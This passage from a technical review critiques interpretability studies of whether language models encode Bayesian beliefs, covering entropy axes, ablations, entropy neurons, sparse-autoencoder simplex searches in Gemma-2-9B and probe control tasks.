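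They call the value space low-dimensional in all nine models, although the shares for mixed prompts run from 14.1% to 99.7%. They describe their thresholds as heuristic, and it is hard to tell what share would have counted as a failure. They compare the shares with those for random data. If the 1,024 coordinates of Pythia-410M's value vectors varied equally and independently, two components would hold about 0.2% of the variance, or somewhat more in a small sample. Every model easily exceeds that, but so would almost any real data, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others for many reasons unrelated to belief. For example, if the prompts ended in one of three tokens, and that token largely determined the value vector, the vectors would form three tight clusters. The centers of three clusters always lie in a plane, so two components would hold nearly all the variance,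 as they do in Pythia-410M. A dominant PC1 also appeared in the LSTM that failed the artificial hidden Markov task.

Agarwal and colleagues also report conflicting figures for Pythia-410M. In their main table of results, PC1 alone holds 79.6% of the variance for mixed prompts and 58.0% for mathematics, so the dominant axis weakens in a single domain, the opposite of the prediction. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 12 to 25% for mixed prompts and 81% for mathematics, which would strongly confirm the prediction. They also give conflicting figures for the first two components in Phi-2 (60.6% and 34%) and Llama-3.2-1B (51.4% and 33.3%). Different prompts or ways of preparing the vectors could explain these conflicts, but then the share of variance depends heavily on such choices and is a poor invariant.

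### How closely the axis follows predictive entropy

The abstract describes the correlation between the axis and predictive entropy as strong. The rank correlations for three of the models are more modest:

| Model | Mixed prompts | Mathematics only |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −0.32 | −0.14 |
| Phi-2 | +0.34 | +0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.59 | −0.51 |

Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in the entropy ranks that the axis accounts for, which ranges from 35% for Llama with mixed prompts to 2% for Pythia with mathematics. In Pythia and Phi-2, the correlation halves in the single-domain condition, which should have isolated the axis most cleanly.

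Agarwal and colleagues attribute the differences in sign to convention. They are right about the differences between models, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Llama's change of sign between sets of prompts needs more explanation. If they fitted one axis to all the prompts, the relationship with entropy really reversed. If they fitted a separate axis to each set, the axes may be largely unrelated, and the angle between them would show whether Llama has one uncertainty axis or several.

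It would also help to know how well PC1 tracks simpler things, such as prompt length or the identity of the last token, and whether PC2 or PC10 tracks entropy better than PC1 does. Some correlation between the largest direction of variation and a quantity as pervasive as predictive entropy isn't surprising by itself.

### Two coins

Even a perfect correlation with predictive entropy would not determine the posterior. For example, suppose an observer has one coin known to be fair and another that is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. The next toss of each coin has a predictive entropy of one bit. The posterior entropy is zero for the first coin, because the observer knows it is fair, but one bit for the second, because the observer doesn't know which kind it is.

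| Coin | Predictive entropy before a toss | Posterior entropy before a toss | Predictive entropy after a toss | Posterior entropy after a toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In general, with θ for the latent variable and x for the next observation, predictive entropy has two parts:

H(x) = Σ P(θ) H(x | θ) + I(x; θ)

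The first part is the uncertainty that would remain if the observer knew θ. The second, the mutual information, is how much the next observation is expected to reveal about θ. The whole bit of uncertainty is in the first part for the fair coin and in the second for the other coin.

Only the second part reflects doubt about the latent variable, and in prose it can be very small. Before the first word of the text that is either a recipe or a chemistry note, the posterior over genres has an entropy of one bit. The uncertainty about whether the next word is "flask" is 0.042 bits, of which only 0.002 bits come from not knowing the genre. A network could therefore represent its predictive entropy very accurately and contain almost no information about its uncertainty over the genre.

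As with Mess3, the network has to compute its next-token probabilities anyway, so one would expect any predictor to have an axis near the output that partly tracks their entropy. An investigator could test whether the axis represents more than this by describing the two coins to a model in separate prompts. The prompts should land at different points on the axis if it represents posterior entropy, but close together if it represents predictive entropy, since the next toss is equally uncertain for both coins.

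### Keys and attention

As in the artificial tasks, the evidence for orthogonal keys depends on the baseline. Agarwal and colleagues measured cosines between the columns of the matrix that turns residual-stream vectors into keys. They compared these with random vectors of 64 coordinates, the size of one attention head, which have an average absolute cosine of 0.10 (they print 0.11 in places). But a column of Pythia-410M's key matrix has 1,024 entries, one for each coordinate of the residual stream, and random columns of that length have an average absolute cosine of only 0.025. Pythia's average of 0.11 to 0.13 is four to five times that. Llama's average of 0.15 to 0.18 is higher than even the 64-coordinate baseline.

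For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys to 512 numbers, Agarwal and colleagues did use the matching dimension, which gave a random baseline of 0.035. They describe the model's cosine of 0.043 as slightly better than random, though a higher cosine means less orthogonality.

The second baseline is Pythia before training, with reported cosines of 0.35 to 0.45. These values are strangely high, because networks normally start from independent random weights, whose columns should have cosines near the random value of 0.025. Cosines around 0.4 are typical of random vectors with only four coordinates. Until someone explains these starting values, the drop during training can't support a claim that training made the keys orthogonal.

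Attention sharpening varies too much between models to be an invariant, and Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that it is one. They attribute its weakness in Mistral to a design that lets each position attend only to a window of recent tokens. They also argue that sharpening is sufficient but not necessary for updating beliefs, so they classify Mistral as a boundary case instead of a counterexample. That may be correct, but it means that the absence of sharpening doesn't count against the theory, even though its presence counts as support.

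### Labels as evidence

Agarwal and colleagues then gave the models a task with a calculable posterior, to test whether the axis responds to evidence. They call it SULA, for Synthetic Unary Likelihood Augmentation. A prompt contains k statements that particular words are "positive" or "negative", followed by a new word. Behind them is a hidden class, positive or negative at even odds, and each label matches it with probability 0.9. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative labels, the posterior odds are

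P(positive) / P(negative) = 9^(n₊ − n₋)

They wrote 250 prompts for each value of k (0, 1, 2, 4 and 8). The table shows what the formula implies when all the labels in a prompt agree.

| Labels seen | Probability of the favoured class | Posterior entropy | Entropy of the next label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.47 bits | 0.68 bits |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.10 bits | 0.50 bits |
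| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.002 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 8 | nearly 1 | nearly 0 | 0.47 bits |

The models' predictive entropy fell as k rose. It differed from the posterior entropy by an average of 0.44 bits for Pythia-410M, 0.36 for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.31 for Phi-2 and 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B. Agarwal and colleagues consider these errors large compared with those on the artificial tasks, but consistent with approximate Bayesian updating, since nobody trained the models on such prompts.

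The comparison again mixes predictive entropy with posterior entropy. If the new word's label is as unreliable as the others, an ideal Bayesian's predictive entropy is at least 0.47 bits, even when the class is certain. Its average "error" against the posterior entropy would be 0.31 bits on the prompts in the table, the same as Phi-2's. If the model is instead supposed to name the class itself, the two entropies are equal and the ideal Bayesian's error is zero. The task description fits both readings.

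An error of 0.3 or 0.4 bits doesn't show that a model is updating. A forecaster that reported 0.095 bits for every prompt would be off by 0.29 bits on average, a smaller error than that of Pythia, Llama or Phi-2. The real prompts also included conflicting labels, but if those followed the stated odds, they would change this average by no more than about 0.05 bits. The falling trend is better evidence of updating than the size of the error, because a constant forecaster wouldn't show it.

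### What moves along the axis

As k rose, the prompts also moved along PC1. The correlation between k and position on the axis was 0.86 in Pythia-410M, 0.60 in Phi-2 and 0.32 in Llama. Pythia had the strongest correlation but also the largest error of the three, so movement along the axis doesn't seem to indicate accurate updating.

A prompt with eight examples is also longer and more repetitive than a prompt with one. This makes its format easier to predict, which could lower predictive entropy and shift the activations without any inference about a class. Agarwal and colleagues ran three controls to rule out explanations like this. The movement remained when they replaced the two label words with other symbols, but largely disappeared when they shuffled the labels or masked the words the labels applied to.

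These controls don't fit the task as printed. The formula for the posterior uses only the numbers of positive and negative labels. Shuffling the labels within a prompt or masking the words changes neither number, so the posterior should stay the same. But Agarwal and colleagues state that it becomes flat in both conditions, at one bit for every k.

One passage describes the shuffling differently, as drawing each label afresh at random. The posterior wouldn't be flat in that case either, because random labels are often lopsided and a reader who doesn't know they are random would update on them. The average posterior entropy would be 0.47 bits after one label and 0.32 after eight. A reader would stay at one bit only if told about the randomisation, which the prompt doesn't mention.

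So if the activations did stop moving, the models weren't following the printed posterior. Alternatively, the prompts may have contained evidence that the formula omits. Agarwal and colleagues refer to "glimpses" and "carrier words", which suggests the words may have been informative in the version they ran.

The controls keep prompt length the same, so they count against length as the sole cause. They don't rule out that the model simply tends to repeat the most common label so far. Such a model will be confident when the labels agree and unsure when they are random, even if it has no representation of a hidden class.

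The most encouraging result is that position on the axis has a rank correlation of 0.65 to 0.80 with posterior entropy in Pythia, Phi-2 and Llama. For Llama this is at least twice the correlation with k, the number of labels in the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues imply that posterior entropy depends only on k when they say that it falls steadily with k, but the two correlations would then be equally strong. Position on the axis may therefore depend on how far the labels agree as well as on how many there are. A direct test would fix k at eight and vary the labels from an even split to all the same. Posterior entropy would then range from one bit to almost zero in prompts of the same length.

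### DeepSeek-V2-Lite

DeepSeek-V2-Lite has the static pattern but fails the task. Restricting its prompts to mathematics raised the share of variance captured by two components from 14.1% to 39.1%, a larger proportional increase than in Llama. But on the labelled words, its position on PC1 was almost uncorrelated with posterior entropy (−0.03) and with k (−0.01). Its average error was 0.59 bits, not far below the 0.69 bits of a forecaster that ignores the labels and always reports one bit.

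Agarwal and colleagues point to the model's compressed attention, which squeezes keys and values through the 512-number bottleneck. They also tested DeepSeek-LLM-7B, an earlier DeepSeek model with standard attention, and its attention entropy fell by 51%, compared with 5% for V2-Lite. However, the two models differ in more than attention, because V2-Lite also divides its feed-forward layers among specialised "experts".

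They interpret this to mean that V2-Lite formed the geometric scaffold for Bayesian inference in training but can't use it while reading a prompt. The result is equally consistent with the scaffold having nothing to do with inference. Either way, someone who had only V2-Lite's geometry would have wrongly concluded that the model updates its beliefs as it reads. Static geometry therefore can't establish whether a model does this when nobody can calculate the posterior, which was the main reason for studying it.

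### Cutting the axis

Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether Pythia-410M uses the axis, by removing it from the value vectors at layer 12 or layer 23 while the model worked on the labelled words. With u as a unit vector along the axis, the edited vector is

v′ = v − (v·u)u

As a control, they removed a random direction instead. Before the edit, position on the entropy axis had a correlation of about 0.27 to 0.32 with the model's predictive entropy. Removing the axis reduced this almost to zero, while removing a random direction changed it by only around 0.01. They also tried the reverse, keeping only one direction. The correlation remained when they kept the entropy axis and almost disappeared when they kept a random direction.

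Simple algebra guarantees these outcomes, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that the axis has a privileged role in representing uncertainty. The edited vector's position on the axis is v·u − (v·u)(u·u), which is zero for every prompt because u·u = 1. A quantity that is always zero can't correlate with anything, and the small values the paper reports are probably rounding error. A random direction in a space this large is nearly perpendicular to u, so removing it leaves v·u almost unchanged. Any direction that initially correlated with entropy would give the same results, including one that tracked prompt length.

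Removing the entropy axis had little effect on the model's behaviour. The model's error and its correlation with the Bayesian entropy changed only modestly, and removing the axis didn't consistently do more harm than removing a random direction. Shifting activations along the axis by one standard deviation had small effects in a consistent direction, while random shifts did not.

The lack of clear damage is more striking because removing PC1 takes out far more of the variance than removing a random direction, which was the control. PC1 by definition holds the most variance of any direction, whereas a random direction holds about a thousandth of the total on average.

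Agarwal and colleagues accept that the axis is not a bottleneck and view it as "a stable readout of a distributed inference process", with the computation spread over many directions and layers. The experiment is consistent with this, since a model could easily route information around one edited layer through the residual stream, but it isn't evidence that the process is distributed. Editing several layers at once would be a stricter test. The methods section describes such an edit at five layers, though the discussion lists multi-layer ablations as future work.

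### Neurons that regulate confidence

Other research has found components that do change predictive entropy in two of the same models. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied individual units in the last feed-forward layer. The units they call entropy neurons have unusually large output weights but barely favour any token over another.

Entropy neurons act through LayerNorm, the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes a score for each token. They write to the residual stream in directions that have almost no effect on the scores. This makes the residual stream vector longer, so LayerNorm shrinks everything else in it, including the parts that determine the scores. Suppose "butter" leads "salt" by 2 points and no other word has a meaningful chance. The softmax gives "butter"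 a probability of 0.88, with an entropy of 0.53 bits. If an entropy neuron halves the scores, the lead drops to 1 point, the probability falls to 0.73, and the entropy rises to 0.84 bits. "Butter" is still the most likely word, and no belief about the recipe has changed.

To test the mechanism in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, first with the LayerNorm scale free to vary and then with it held constant. For 100 random neurons, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the change was much smaller with the scale held constant, so most of their effect on the loss had passed through LayerNorm. They found similar neurons in Pythia-410M, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, although LayerNorm accounted for only about 40% of the effect in Pythia and Gemma, compared with 80% in Phi-2 and Llama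 2.

Pythia-410M also has "token frequency neurons", which move its predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training data. When the model is uncertain, its predictions come closer to those frequencies.

A case study by Stolfo and colleagues bears directly on the labelled words. They repeated 100 tokens of web text, so that the second half of the input was easy to predict by copying. Induction heads, the attention heads that specialise in such copying, increased the activity of an entropy neuron, which kept GPT-2 from becoming overconfident. Limiting that neuron to its average from before the repetition cut the predictive entropy by up to 70%, and disabling the induction heads lowered the neuron's activity. A prompt with eight statements of the same form also contains much that can be copied, so activity linked to repetition could rise with k and shift both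 the activations and the entropy.

Later experiments support the causal part of this account. *INTRYGUE* (2026) reports that fixing the top 30 entropy neurons at their average values lowered the entropy of generated answers in three models, while doing the same to 50 random neurons had almost no effect. The behavioural results for the entropy axis lacked this kind of random control. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that removing three entropy neurons from GPT-2 Medium changed the entropy far more than it changed the choice of token.

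The neurons can't be the source of the axis, because they are in the last feed-forward layer and their output comes too late to affect the value vectors of the last attention layer. A signal from earlier layers, such as one indicating that the text is repeating, could reach both the neurons and the value vectors.

Entropy neurons also don't explain how a model determines when to be uncertain. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) classes the work of Stolfo and colleagues as evidence about calibrating the output, which is separate from how a model's confidence forms while it answers. A model with a real posterior would still need some way to turn it into suitably cautious predictions, and entropy neurons could do this. They also don't account for the large differences in confidence between base and chat models, which have mostly the same entropy neurons with very similar weights,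 according to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025).

### Ordered curves in a larger model

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) examined those differences in Llama-3.1-70B and found curves much like those Agarwal and colleagues describe. They grouped the model's layer 21 activations into ranges of predictive entropy and plotted the average for each range. The averages formed an ordered, one-dimensional curve. Grouping by surprise, meaning how low a probability the model had assigned to the latest token, also produced an ordered curve.

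The base model's entropy curve for web text and the chat model's entropy curve for its own answers lay in almost perpendicular directions across all 80 layers. Most of that separation remained when G. and Lindsey used only the chat model, kept the conversation format the same, and varied whether the chat model or another model had written the assistant's replies. A network's uncertainty axis may therefore depend on who wrote the text.

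Steering the chat model's activations along the entropy curve barely changed its predictive entropy, which agrees with the failed ablations in Pythia. But steering them along the surprise curve toward higher surprise made the next prediction less certain, and steering toward lower surprise made it more certain.

A rule of that kind doesn't need a posterior, and its output can move in the opposite direction from posterior entropy. In the recipe example, "flask" is more surprising than "heat" (probability 0.0033 when it appears, compared with 0.0150), but it lowers the posterior entropy from 0.92 to 0.72 bits because it is strong evidence for the chemistry note.

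## The search for belief simplices in Gemma-2-9B

Agarwal and colleagues looked for an axis that tracks how uncertain a model is. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson looked for a model's beliefs in the form of triangles or tetrahedra in its activations, whose corners might represent certainty about some hidden property of the text. He searched Gemma-2-9B, an open model that Google released in 2024, without choosing the property in advance.

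This lets the investigator find the model's own categories, but the variable is named only afterwards, so the study depends on its controls more than most studies do.

### From features to triangles

A sparse autoencoder produces a sum of learned directions, each with a strength that depends on the token. A direction with its strength is called a feature. Levinson used an autoencoder that Google DeepMind had trained on layer 20. It has about 16,000 features, of which about 68 are active at a typical token.

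One feature can't represent a belief over three possibilities, because such a belief varies in two dimensions. The autoencoder would have to spread it over several features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes this happening with structures such as the days of the week, where each feature responds to one region and only the whole group reveals the shape. Levinson looked for such groups in four steps:

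1. Sort the feature directions into clusters that each lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace. He did this twice, with 512 clusters and with 768.
2. At each token where any feature in a cluster is active, add up that cluster's features and ignore the rest.
3. Fit a simplex to the resulting points with AANet, a neural network that describes each point as a weighted mixture of a few extreme points. The weights are the point's barycentric coordinates.
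4. Repeat the fit with two to seven corners, and keep clusters whose error stops falling sharply at some number of corners above two.

Thirteen clusters remained, with 4 to 26 features each. Eleven fit a triangle and two fit a tetrahedron. Levinson excluded shapes with two corners because they look the same as ordinary features. The search therefore can't find a belief about a variable with only two values, such as whether a text is a recipe or a chemistry note.

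*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) had already clustered feature directions in GPT-2 and found circles of days, months and years. A circle in calendar order is more distinctive than a triangle, because the centres of any three groups of points form a triangle.

### A trial with five known processes

Levinson first tried the method on a small transformer for which he could calculate the correct beliefs. Its training data followed the design of Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, with five processes merged into each token. The transformer's top prediction was right 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

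He sorted the features into six clusters. In the best setting, five of the clusters each matched a different process and the sixth was noise. A linear regression from cluster to belief gave R² values of 0.89, 0.72 and 0.31 for the three Mess3 processes and 0.55 and 0.58 for the other two, an average of 0.61.

The method therefore separated five processes without being told what they were, but it is less clear that it recovered beliefs. In Mess3, the latest symbol alone explains roughly 80% of the variance in the correct belief, or more in some versions. Features that only detected the latest symbol would do better than two of the three Mess3 clusters. In *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai decoded beliefs about a mixture of two Mess3 processes from the full residual stream, and even an untrained network gave an R² of about 0.45.

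Levinson also needed the correct beliefs to identify the best of the 13 limits he tried on the number of active features. He couldn't tune the search in Gemma this way.

### The tiling artifact

The main danger in the Gemma search is what Levinson calls the tiling artifact. Suppose one feature is active only in recipes, another only in chemistry notes and a third only in food-science articles. Their combined activity would fit a triangle well, with every text at a corner. But the features would be three separate labels, and no point in the triangle would represent a text that might be either a recipe or a chemistry note.

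However, tiling doesn't rule out a belief, because different features also covered different parts of the correct Mess3 triangle in the small transformer. The test for a belief is whether positions between the corners carry information.

Levinson tested this by comparing two ways of predicting Gemma's output. He picked the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities varied most across a set of text positions. For each token, he fitted a linear model that predicted its log-probability from the barycentric coordinates, and other models that each predicted it from the strength of one feature in the cluster. He scored all the models on held-out data. A cluster passed if the coordinates gave a significantly higher R² than the best single feature across the 50 tokens.

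He ran the test separately on positions near the corners and those in the interior. The interior matters more because a reasoner who is uncertain between the possibilities would be there.

He divided the features into random groups as null controls and put them through the same geometric screening, which three groups passed. The table shows the five real clusters that passed at least one test, then the three null clusters. The first number in a cluster's name is the number of clusters in that run.

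| Cluster | Possible meaning of the corners | Features | Tokens won near corners | Tokens won in interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | content words, function words, specialised vocabulary | 26 | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| 512_229 | simple, formal or complex syntax | 22 | 100% | 58% | not tested |
| 512_471 | simple, formal third-person or instructional text | 10 | 0% | 84% | not tested |
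| 512_504 | function words, nouns, predicates | 22 | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| 768_596 | third, first or second person | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| 512_138 (null) | – | 51 | 0% | 0% | 0.358 |
| 512_345 (null) | – | 47 | 6% | 0% | 0.150 |
| 768_310 (null) | – | 17 | 22% | 0% | 0.272 |

Three clusters passed near the corners and four passed in the interior. The weakest pass was cluster 512_229 in the interior, with a p-value of 0.003, which would not be significant after a standard correction for the 26 tests on real clusters.

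Cluster 512_17, the only one whose corners received consistently clear labels, failed both tests. Its corners seemed to represent instructional text, promotional text and metadata, which makes it the most similar of the 13 clusters to the recipe example.

### Five passes against none

Levinson calls the contrast between five real clusters and no null clusters his central result. With only three null clusters, it is weak evidence. If passing had nothing to do with being real, all five passes would still fall among the 13 real clusters 29% of the time:

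C(13,5) / C(16,5) = 1,287 / 4,368 = 0.29

Nine null clusters, all failing, would have brought this below 5%.

The paper also contradicts itself about the null result. In the table and the text, all three null clusters fail both tests, but Levinson writes in the table's caption that one passes in the interior. An appendix gives different near-corner results for two of the null clusters (2% and 16% instead of 6% and 22%), so the paper may combine results from different runs. If the caption is right, one of the three null clusters (33%) passed, compared with 38% of the real ones.

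Random groups are an easy control in other ways too. If features were active independently at the average rate, then when one feature in a random group of 17 was active, another would be active only about 6% of the time. Real clusters contain related directions, so their features may be active together more often. Coordinates in the null clusters also had to beat the best of up to 51 features, compared with at most 26 in the real clusters.

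Thirteen real clusters survived the screening, compared with only three random groups, and Levinson takes this as further evidence of low-dimensional structure. That is reasonable, but such structure is common. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that clusters of feature directions in published autoencoders for GPT-2 had a median of 2.18 directions for every dimension needed to capture 80% of their variance. The median for Mistral-7B was 1.67, and unrelated directions would give about 1.25. The clustering algorithm also searches for directions that share a subspace, so its clusters should pass a geometric screen more often than random groups. A stricter control would run the same algorithm on artificial directions.

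### Two coordinates against one feature

A larger problem is that the test compares models with different numbers of predictors. A triangle's three barycentric coordinates sum to one, so they provide two free numbers for predicting a token's probability, while a single feature provides only one. A tetrahedron provides three.

Tiling alone can therefore make a cluster pass the test. Suppose the three kinds of text in the tiling example are equally common, and a certain token has a log-probability of −4 in recipes, −6 in food-science articles and −8 in chemistry notes. The coordinates identify the kind of text, so they predict the log-probability with an R² of 1. The recipe feature can only separate recipes from the other two, so its R² is 0.75. The coordinates predict better than the feature even though every text is at a corner and there are no mixtures.

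The recipe and chemistry features together would also give an R² of 1. The best pair of features is therefore a fairer comparison for a triangle, and the best three for a tetrahedron. The five passes rule out only the version of the tiling artifact in which a single feature explains the result, although Levinson concludes that they directly rule out the artifact.

AANet gives the coordinates another advantage because it can transform its input nonlinearly. In cluster 512_229, one feature accounts for nearly all the activity at two of the three corners, so those corners can differ only in how strongly that feature is active. The coordinates may perform better because they capture a curved relationship that a linear fit to the feature's strength misses. Allowing the other models to fit curves would test this.

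The indices in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* could also help. They measure whether a cloud of points splits into independent one-dimensional features or into features that don't occur together, as in the tiling example.

The very small p-values exaggerate the evidence. Several are below 10⁻¹⁵, about the lowest possible with 50 pairs, which only means that the coordinates did better on every token. The calculation treats the tokens as independent, but their probabilities come from the same text positions, and a rise in one token's probability must lower others. If the 50 tokens behaved like five independent groups, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/32, or 0.03, and 26 tests on real clusters would produce about one result that extreme by chance.

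The sizes of the differences are more informative. Near the corners of 512_181, the coordinates had an average R² of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for the best feature. The corresponding values were 0.38 and 0.24 near the corners of 512_229, and 0.44 and 0.31 in the interior of 512_504. These are real improvements in prediction, and the interior results for 512_181 and 512_504 are the most promising in the study. But Levinson suggests that 512_181 may combine several overlapping distinctions instead of one belief. Nineteen of its 26 features are practically inactive at all three corners.

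### Grammatical person

Levinson focuses mostly on cluster 768_596, the only one that both passed a barycentric test and had a positive steering score. Its corners seem to correspond to text in the third, first and second person.

Grammatical person would be a plausible latent variable. After "Yesterday", a reader may not know whether the next word will be "I" or "she", and a belief about this would help predict both. An uncertain reader's belief would lie in the interior of the simplex, but the cluster's coordinates did not help prediction there. Near the corners, the coordinates had an average R² of 0.27, compared with 0.22 for the best feature. In the interior, the coordinates had −0.003, slightly worse than always guessing the average, and the best feature had 0.09.

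The test puts a true posterior at a small disadvantage because it fits straight lines to log-probabilities, whereas a posterior averages probabilities. But this mismatch can't account for an R² near zero. If the posterior in the recipe example were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a straight line would still explain 94% of the variation in the log-probability of "flask".

A belief could also affect only later words, as with the first bit of each triplet in RRXOR, and a test based on the next token would miss it. This would explain a failure in the interior, but the result still wouldn't be evidence for a posterior.

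An investigator could make the test much more specific to posteriors. Let p₁(w), p₂(w) and p₃(w) be the average probabilities of the word w at the three corners. If the coordinates b₁, b₂ and b₃ are a posterior over the corners, and the corners are all that matters for w, then in the interior

P(w) = b₁p₁(w) + b₂p₂(w) + b₃p₃(w)

The investigator would measure everything on the right-hand side beforehand, so there would be nothing left to fit.

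It is doubtful that the corners represent a belief about grammatical person. A single feature accounts for at least 97% of the activity at each corner. According to automatically generated descriptions, these features respond to code and programming concepts, non-profit organisations and donations, and conversational phrases. Such descriptions are often crude, but they suggest three separate detectors at least as much as a single belief.

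Evaluators also could not recognise the second-person corner. Levinson had one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, describe the corners, and another, Qwen-2.5-72B, match new text to the descriptions. Qwen correctly matched only 6.9% of the text near this corner, although 78% of all near-corner samples (8,258 of 10,536) were near it. Levinson calls it a phantom vertex and suggests it represents a common default state.

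A theory from Ray and colleagues offers one explanation for a default corner. They consider data from several sources, where each text comes from just one. A reader's belief about a source's hidden state is multiplied by the probability that the text came from that source. When this probability is low, all beliefs about the source's state shrink towards zero. A variable with two values would therefore occupy a triangle, with one corner for each value and a third for "not applicable". Ray and colleagues found the equivalent shapes, two cones, in a transformer trained on a mixture of two Mess3 processes, with an R² of 0.985.

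If 768_596 has this form, its total activity should be close to zero at the phantom corner. Levinson reports each feature's share of the activity, but the total can't be calculated from those shares. The theory also suggests his search could miss some beliefs. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), autoencoders trained on artificial shapes that varied in distance from the origin, as these cones do, didn't keep adding features to tile the shapes. A belief spread over very few features might not form a cluster.

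### Steering towards a corner

To test whether Gemma uses the triangles, Levinson added a direction pointing towards a chosen corner, let the model continue the text, and used Qwen to judge whether the continuation matched that corner's description. He tried three strengths and three ways of applying the change, from a single position to every generated token. The scores appear to be for the best of these nine combinations, which would raise them for both real and null clusters.

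Only clusters with at least two recognisable corners qualified for the steering test. Four of the five clusters that had passed a barycentric test did not qualify, so the two tests could have agreed only on the fifth, 768_596. If steering scores were unrelated to the barycentric test, 768_596 would have had a one in eight chance of the top score among the eight real clusters that qualified.

Its score of 0.419 was the highest, but a null cluster came second with 0.358. The average was 0.28 for the eight real clusters and 0.26 for the three null ones. On average, steering towards a corner therefore worked about as well with random groups of features as with real clusters. Levinson accepts that the scores do little to distinguish real clusters from null ones.

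Steering in 768_596 worked best between the third-person and first-person corners, with accuracies of 0.667 and 0.429 in the two directions. This shows at most that the cluster's directions influence the kind of text Gemma writes, which a pair of ordinary features could also do. An investigator could test the belief more directly, and without a judge, by moving the activations partway between the corners and checking whether the probabilities of "I" and "she" change in the proportions the coordinates imply.

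Another check raises doubts about how much the corners matter to Gemma's predictions. Levinson compared how much next-token distributions differed between corners with how much they differed within the same corner. For 768_596, they differed only 3.7% more between corners. For the null clusters, the figure was 11% to 33%, higher than for eight of the 13 real clusters.

### The missing labels

Levinson describes his results as preliminary evidence of "genuine belief-like geometry". He doesn't claim to have shown that the coordinates are probabilities, and he acknowledges that correlated surface features could produce the same triangles. He also studied only one layer of one model. Given the comparison with single features and the small number of null clusters, it is generous to call the results even preliminary evidence of beliefs rather than of related features. The study more strongly supports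 the narrower claim that some groups of features predict Gemma's output better together than any one of them does alone.

According to Levinson, the evaluation lacks a dataset in which investigators can reliably label where a text belongs in the simplex. Grammatical person may be easier to label than he suggests, because the next pronoun often reveals it. An investigator could cut off a text just before a pronoun and check whether the coordinates predict the pronoun's grammatical person. That would test whether the cluster contains information about person, though the labels alone would not give the correct posterior.

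No one appears to have published a repeat of the search with more null clusters or on another model. The closest later work controls the hidden variable, so that the correct beliefs are known. Jerpelea did this in natural-looking text. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* reports that Balcells and colleagues instead gave pretrained language models tokens generated by a hidden Markov model that was new to them, and found that the language models reconstructed the belief geometry and used it. The same paper repeated the decoding on three pairs of Qwen models, before and after post-training. The beliefs could still be decoded after post-training, including the parts that don't affect the next token, and the best R² for the full belief changed by at most 0.05. Language models can therefore form belief simplices for a new process as they read, but these experiments used artificial streams whose hidden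 states the researchers knew.

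## Structure found in random networks and random labels

Levinson steered Gemma about as well with random groups of features as with his real clusters. Other researchers have applied standard interpretability methods to random labels, untrained networks and invented categories, and often got results that looked like structure even though there was none to find. A search for beliefs needs a control for each of these cases.

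### Probes that learn random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes for parts of speech. Such a probe takes a word's vector from a language model, in this case ELMo, and predicts which of 45 grammatical tags the word has in its sentence. To find out how much of the accuracy came from the probe itself, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so "flask" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. Grammar is no help with these tags. A probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define

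selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe scores 0.1 percentage points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its extra capacity mostly goes into memorising. Testing on new sentences doesn't reveal this, because most of their words also appear in the training sentences.

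Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 and 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may arise because it makes it easier to tell which word is present.

A similar control could be used for belief probes. In the recipe example, "heat" adds 1 to the log-odds of a recipe and "flask" subtracts 3. A researcher could reassign such scores at random among words of similar frequency, add them up for each text, and train a second probe to predict the resulting fake posterior. If the second probe did as well as the original, the original probe could be doing the Bayesian arithmetic itself, rather than reading out a posterior the model had computed.

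Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in the control task. The best solution to the control task is therefore pure memorisation, quite unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags is always due to the probe. Its method reached 74.48% on them, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A network's vectors usually identify the word, so they already contain the information needed to look up a random tag. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead score a probe by how compactly the labels can be encoded with it, which also counts the effort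 of learning them.

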